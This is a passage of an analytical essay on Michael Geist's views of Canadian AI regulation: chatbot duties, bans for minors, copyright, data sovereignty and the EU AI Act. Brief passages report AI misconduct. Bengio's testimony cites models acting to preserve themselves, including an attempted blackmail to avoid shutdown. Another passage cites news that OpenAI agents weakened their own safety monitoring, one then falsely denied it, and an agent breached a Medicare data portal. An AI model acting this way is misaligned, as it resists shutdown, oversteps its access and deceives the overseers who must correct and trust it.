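His two positions are still not fully consistent. In March he also objected that finding dangerous users would require analyzing prompts and patterns in private conversations. The crisis duty requires some of that analysis too, but he didn't repeat the objection in June.

People who had wanted chatbots in the bill got much of what they asked for. Laidlaw, who sat on the government's advisory panel, had said she couldn't see how a new online harms bill could leave them out, according to rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026). In Ridder (2026), *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, two AI safety advocates called the bill a good first step. One of them, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, wanted Ottawa to do more about sycophancy,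 chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

In June, Geist objected mainly to which chatbots the bill covers. The bill applies to any system "capable of" simulating a sustained human-like relationship over several sessions. He says this would include every general assistant that remembers past conversations, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether or not its maker intends it as a companion. The bill exempts systems that serve only certain purposes, but leaves those purposes to be defined in regulations, so a company that puts an assistant into office software can't yet tell whether it must comply.

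Geist is right about the uncertainty, but a test based on purpose could be worse. The Tumbler Ridge shooter and Adam Raine both used ChatGPT, a general assistant, and a law covering only products sold as companions could easily have missed both cases. Geist himself had warned that a narrow definition would leave the same models available through other products. Parliament could answer most of his complaint by keeping the "capable of" test and writing the exemptions into the bill.

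### The case against a chatbot ban for minors

Bill C-34 bans under-16s from having social media accounts but not from using chatbots. Manitoba's premier has announced that his province will ban them from both. At a Senate committee in May, a senator asked a panel who supported a ban, and nearly everyone raised a hand. Geist testified on the next panel.

Geist thinks a chatbot ban would be even worse than a social media ban. Companies have built AI into search engines, office software and phones, so age checks could spread to much of what people do online. Children would lose a tool that helps with schoolwork and accessibility. They would also lose access to information, which he thinks could violate the guarantee of free expression in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Some might move to offshore services or run open-source models on their own laptops, without the safety teams that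 large companies employ. He doesn't offer evidence on how many would do this.

He also argues that bans don't work. Geist says that three months after Australia banned under-16s from social media, roughly 70 per cent of those who had previously been active still had access to at least one regulated platform. This is a poor result, but the measure is demanding, because a child who lost four accounts and kept a fifth would still count among the 70 per cent. The figure also leaves out children who would have joined for the first time, and it doesn't show whether those who kept an account spent less time online or came to less harm.

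Chatbots may be harder to restrict, as Geist argues, because people can reach the same model through many products. But some teenagers might give up a chatbot more readily than Instagram, because leaving Instagram means losing touch with friends there. Geist acknowledges that nobody has tested a chatbot ban. The Australian figure gives some reason to doubt that one would work, but his points about privacy and lost benefits don't depend on that figure.

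### Catastrophic risk

Geist doesn't appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His recent posts tagged "AI regulation" are about chatbots, privacy, consultation and similar subjects. He told senators that AI is "one of the most consequential policy challenges we face", but went on to discuss privacy, copyright and transparency.

In his March testimony, *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) urged MPs to "reduce the rhetoric" and "avoid panic-driven policies". He said this while explaining that existing laws and guidelines already apply to AI, and he didn't mention catastrophic risk. These remarks don't show that he is sceptical of that risk, since someone who took it very seriously could also oppose panicked lawmaking.

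One of Geist's arguments touches on catastrophic risk. To show that voluntary commitments are not enough, he cites Anthropic's retreat from the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. He uses the example to argue for an enforceable duty on chatbots. The same reasoning would support binding rules on catastrophic risk, but he hasn't drawn that conclusion.

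At the same March hearing, Yoshua Bengio told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AI systems had shown deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in experiments, including an attempt to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He cited a poll in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, went further, telling MPs that extinction caused by superintelligent AI was the most urgent problem in the field, according to a House of Commons transcript.

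Geist's Act might meet Bengio's demand for transparency about risk management, depending on its wording. In March Geist asked for public access to "AI corporate policies", which could include a company's plans for preventing catastrophe. By April he had narrowed this to policies "on user safety", which might cover only matters such as self-harm and police reports.

Bengio wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe, and he praised Europe's code of practice for letting a regulator stop certain activities. The kind of transparency law Geist wants would do neither. His proposed duty to act responsibly comes closer to Bengio's position, because a regulator would enforce it. But he designed it for chatbots that the public uses, and some of the dangers Bengio describes could arise from a model that a company is still testing or has never released.

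Geist's Act would have made OpenAI publish its safety policies, but none of the three duties would have required it to report either of two incidents involving its agents. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. In October, OpenAI said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Bengio's recommendations that day didn't include incident reports either, although a regulator with the power to stop a system would need to know that something had gone wrong.

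The government has at least asked the public about tracking incidents and agents. In *Privacy, Online Harms and Lawful Access*, the privacy lawyer Fraser (2026) expects an AI bill eventually and thinks the new digital regulator will probably enforce it. Geist could add incident reporting to his Act without giving up anything he has argued for, because companies would report on their own systems and could leave out users' conversations. Requiring companies to prove a model is safe before deploying it would be a much bigger step, and he has not indicated whether he would support it.

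## Innovation and the comparison with the EU AI Act

### What he means by balance

Geist wants AI law to balance innovation and safety, but almost everyone in the debate says this, so the phrase means little until he explains what he is weighing. In his October testimony to the heritage committee, *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, Geist (2025) asked for an analysis of "the risks of both the technology and the policy response".

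Geist mentioned the blocking of news links as one risk of legislation. In 2023 Parliament passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and publishers lost readers.

He applies the same reasoning to AI and culture. Sloppy AI-generated news and video can mislead people, so he favours labelling it, but he wouldn't restrict artists' use of AI. He also thinks minimum quotas for Canadian content, a long-standing tool of Canadian broadcasting policy, don't suit AI and might lead developers to leave Canadian material out.

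Geist doesn't claim that the risks of regulation always outweigh the benefits. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, he said Canada could choose rules that make it a more expensive place to operate, provided it accepted that some investment would go elsewhere. But he offers no way of deciding how much investment a given protection is worth. His forecasts of how companies will react can be as speculative as other people's forecasts about AI. He makes his most specific forecasts about copyright.

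### Copyright and "less Canada in the training data"

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and songs to train AI models. Canada's fair dealing rules allow copying without permission for purposes such as research, education and news reporting, if the use is fair. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover AI training. A text-and-data-mining exception would settle the question by allowing the copying.

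Geist thinks Canada should consider such an exception. He would pair it with the disclosure of training works in his AI Transparency Act, so that creators could find their works and opt out. He opposes forcing developers to buy licences. He predicts that if Canada did so, AI development would move to other countries and developers would drop Canadian works that had become expensive or awkward to use, leaving "less Canada in the training data" and in the answers people get.

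Carys Craig, a copyright scholar at York University, gave another argument for Geist's side in March 2026. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that mandatory licences would create a "pay-to-play system" that the largest companies could afford but start-ups and university researchers could not. She added that the same committee had recommended an exception in 2019.

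In April, the heritage committee called for developers to get each creator's consent before using a work, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI content should be labelled*. Geist (2026) replied in *AI Without Canada* that this would worsen the shortage of Canadian content. Stephens (2026) defended the committee in *Like Wasps at a Picnic* and doubted that any of the purposes listed in Canadian law would cover AI training.

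Creators answered Geist at the Senate hearing. Julia Werneburg spoke for SOCAN, which collects royalties for more than 200,000 Canadian songwriters, composers and publishers. When a senator asked how to protect musicians without hiding Canadian culture from AI, she said "the simple answer is licensing", as it had been for radio, television and streaming. She cited an estimate by CISAC, an international network of royalty collectors, that AI puts up to 24% of music creators' revenue at risk. CISAC has an interest in a high figure, but nobody at the hearing offered a lower estimate.

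Werneburg's best argument was that an exception would cut the new licensing market "off at the knees", since a company has little reason to pay for something it can take for free. She was replying to Geist, who had said that companies will pay for Canadian works they find valuable, and that some have begun to do so. Glenn Rollans, a publisher on the next panel, called the exception an "outrageous idea". He didn't believe developers' warnings that the industry would leave if regulated, which he had heard before.

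An opt-out would give creators back some bargaining power, but only if they could use it before training. Deleting a song from a dataset doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from it. Geist describes creators seeking "content removals" once they know their works are included, which would be too late for many of them. If many Canadians opted out, his own system would also reduce the amount of Canadian content in the training data.

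Geist predicts that developers could respond to the law by leaving Canada or by excluding Canadian content from their training data, but the same developer would not normally need to do both. A developer that moved its training to the United States to avoid Canadian licences could still copy Canadian books there if American courts treat training as fair use. It would have a reason to leave the books out only if Canada's rule covered every model sold in Canada, wherever it was trained.

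The news episode is mixed evidence too. Meta dropped Canadian news, but Google kept it and agreed to pay publishers about $100 million a year. Free copying also doesn't guarantee that training data will include Canadian culture. Véronique Guèvremont of Laval University, who testified beside Geist in October 2025, said the works of minorities and Indigenous peoples are typically missing from that data already, according to the heritage committee's transcript.

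Geist, Werneburg and Rollans all want companies to disclose what they train on. Parliament could require this without deciding who pays, and the disclosures would show how much Canadian material the models now contain.

### Data sovereignty

Geist applies similar reasoning to the billions that governments may spend on Canadian data centres. He argues that the law governing the data matters more than the location of the servers. They "could be in Gatineau", across the river from Parliament, and still not protect anyone. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if they store it abroad. Geist told MPs that Canadian ownership doesn't solve this because any company big enough to keep data secure will probably have ties to the United States. In June 2026 he used the term "sovereignty theatre" for Canadian infrastructure without a privacy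 law strong enough to block foreign demands.

Bennett agreed with him on this. But a Canadian law can't cancel an American court order, so a company might have to choose which country to disobey. Geist's argument also leaves out a use for local servers. Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto told senators that Canada needs to keep critical systems running if a foreign provider or government tries to cut them off, and for that it matters who controls the machines and where they are.

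### What the EU AI Act does

On copyright, Geist cites the EU as an example for Canada, because it has a text-and-data-mining exception with an opt-out. He is much cooler about the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping photos from the internet to build facial recognition databases, as Clearview AI did.
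- **High:** Developers must document and monitor systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Examples are software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products.
- **Limited:** Companies must be open about some uses, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal:** The Act leaves everything else alone.

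A separate chapter of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Among other duties, developers must publish a summary of the content used to train these models, which is a weaker version of the disclosure Geist wants in Canada.

The EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

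The delay occurred because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The standards were due by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline and the next one. By October 2026 they had published one standard, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

### Did Bill C-27 mirror it?

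In March 2026 Geist told MPs that Bill C-27 "largely mirrored the EU approach", referring to AIDA. *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023), written for CIPPIC, which is based at Geist's university, had compared AIDA as tabled with the 2021 European proposal, since neither text was final.

They agreed that the Canadian drafters had drawn on the European proposal. Both texts put the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems, defined AI broadly and described harm in similar ways. But the two differed in ways that matter for Geist's criticism:

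| | AIDA as tabled | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No list of banned uses, though it created some criminal offences | A list of banned uses |
| Riskiest systems | Left to regulations | Categories set out in the text and its annexes |
| Defined terms | 9 | 44 |
| Government use of AI | Not covered | Mostly covered |
| Enforcement | The industry minister, helped by a commissioner from the minister's department | National authorities, with a European board to advise |

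CIPPIC found AIDA weaker on each of these points and wanted Canada to follow Europe more closely. It also wanted an independent regulator. Each EU country sets up or chooses its own authorities, so their independence may vary in practice, but the final Act requires them to exercise their powers independently.

Geist is therefore right about AIDA's general approach but not about its contents. His main complaint in 2023 was that AIDA contained too little, and the European text contained much of what was missing. We can learn very little from AIDA's failure about how an EU-style law would have worked in Canada, because Parliament never had one before it. The government's amendments of November 2023 brought AIDA closer to the European text, so "mirrored" fits the later version better.

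### Did other countries reject it?

In the written version of his March statement, Geist says the European approach failed to find "broad global support". This is mostly true of the Act as a whole, which no other large economy has copied. Geist told senators that Japan wants to be the easiest place in the world to develop AI. But some countries have borrowed the Act's method. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a term AIDA also used.

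Bengio told MPs at the March hearing that California and New York had passed laws on the same template as the EU's, and that China had similar ones. He meant laws requiring the two things he recommended for Canada, openness about risk management and proof of safety. The two American laws cover developers of the most capable models, so they resemble the EU's chapter on general-purpose models far more than its rules on hiring software or exams. Both men can be right, since the risk categories have spread slowly while rules for the most powerful models have spread faster.

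Geist's claim about Europe itself is weaker. He told MPs that France and some other countries had "slowly backed away". A month later he told senators that France and Germany had shifted late in the negotiations because they worried about their domestic markets. That was in 2023, before the Act became law. The two governments mainly objected to binding rules for general-purpose models, and their ambassadors joined the rest of the EU in endorsing the final text in February 2024.

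The 2026 amendments are better evidence of a retreat. They slowed the Act down, but European governments have not given up on it. The Council, where national governments vote, gave the amendments final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes kept the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real".

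### Is dropping an EU-style law justifiable?

Geist was not always critical of Europe's approach. In October 2023 he wanted Canada's rules to be "broadly consistent with where things are headed", provided they met Canadian standards, according to openparliament.ca. He said the government's promised changes would make AIDA more like Europe's law, and complained that they weren't yet in writing. In February 2024 Geist (2024) introduced a podcast episode on the EU Act by saying that people heralded it as a model for Canada, without endorsing that view himself.

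By March 2026 Geist was warning that reviving Bill C-27 could undermine Canada's competitiveness, although he still saw a possible role for risk-based analysis. In April he said Canada had no foreign model it could simply follow. In June he called the government's decision to scrap an EU-style law "justifiable", because the framework hadn't been widely adopted around the world and the EU had struggled to implement it.

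Geist's emphasis has changed a good deal, from AIDA's lack of detail to its European design. His underlying principle, that Canada should keep up with other countries, may not have changed, because the world seemed to be heading towards Europe's approach in 2023 and no longer did by 2026. But that principle doesn't show which rules are good. It would also have supported a strong Canadian law if other countries had followed it.

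The Act's implementation problems are a good reason not to copy its timetable, but a weaker reason to reject its content. Late standards don't show that rules on hiring software are harmful, and Canada could have waited for the standards and then used them.

The gaps Geist found in the June strategy included automated hiring and police use of AI. The EU Act addresses both, with duties for hiring software and limits on police use of facial recognition. Under his transparency law, job applicants would learn that a computer had assessed them, but employers wouldn't have to check the software for bias. If he thinks Canada should do without the European rules, he needs to propose another way to fill these gaps.

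### Bennett's and Bengio's defence

Both experts who testified beside Geist in March defended the EU Act. Bennett said it had got its categories and framework "about right", despite flaws in its implementation. He wanted Canada to ban the most manipulative systems, require risk assessments for high-risk ones and give people a remedy when a computer wrongly denies them something. He urged MPs to be sceptical of the claim that detailed rules drive away investment, since clear rules can also reduce a company's legal risks.

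Bengio agreed with him and went further. A Bloc Québécois MP had asked whether Europe was a good model, given that companies develop more AI in the United States. Bengio called the link between Europe's law and its lag in AI a "myth", and blamed cautious investors and a lack of self-confidence in both Europe and Canada. He said all but one of the American companies had accepted the requirements of the law and its code of practice, and that the code mostly covers things they were already doing.

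The timing supports Geist. Europe was behind in AI before any of the EU AI Act applied, and the Act's high-risk rules still don't apply. Canada has no AI statute, yet the government's own experts complained that the country turns too little of its research into large companies. Investors might have stayed away because they expected strict rules, but if so, there should be evidence of it.

However, Bengio's evidence is mostly about large companies such as OpenAI and Google, which already had safety staff and could handle the paperwork. A 20-person company selling software to screen job applicants would find compliance harder, and the EU has postponed the rules that would cost it most. Geist said only that an EU-style law could "potentially" hurt Canada's competitiveness, and OpenAI finding a code easy to follow doesn't refute that.

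Better evidence should be available after December 2027. If Geist is right, European start-ups in hiring, credit and education should raise less money or move abroad more often than start-ups in fields the Act does not regulate, and there should be no similar gap in Britain and Canada. If investment does not fall and regulators find biased systems that companies then have to fix, Bennett and Bengio will have the better case. Researchers would need to measure compliance costs separately for small firms, because an average that included Google would hide the problem that worries Geist.
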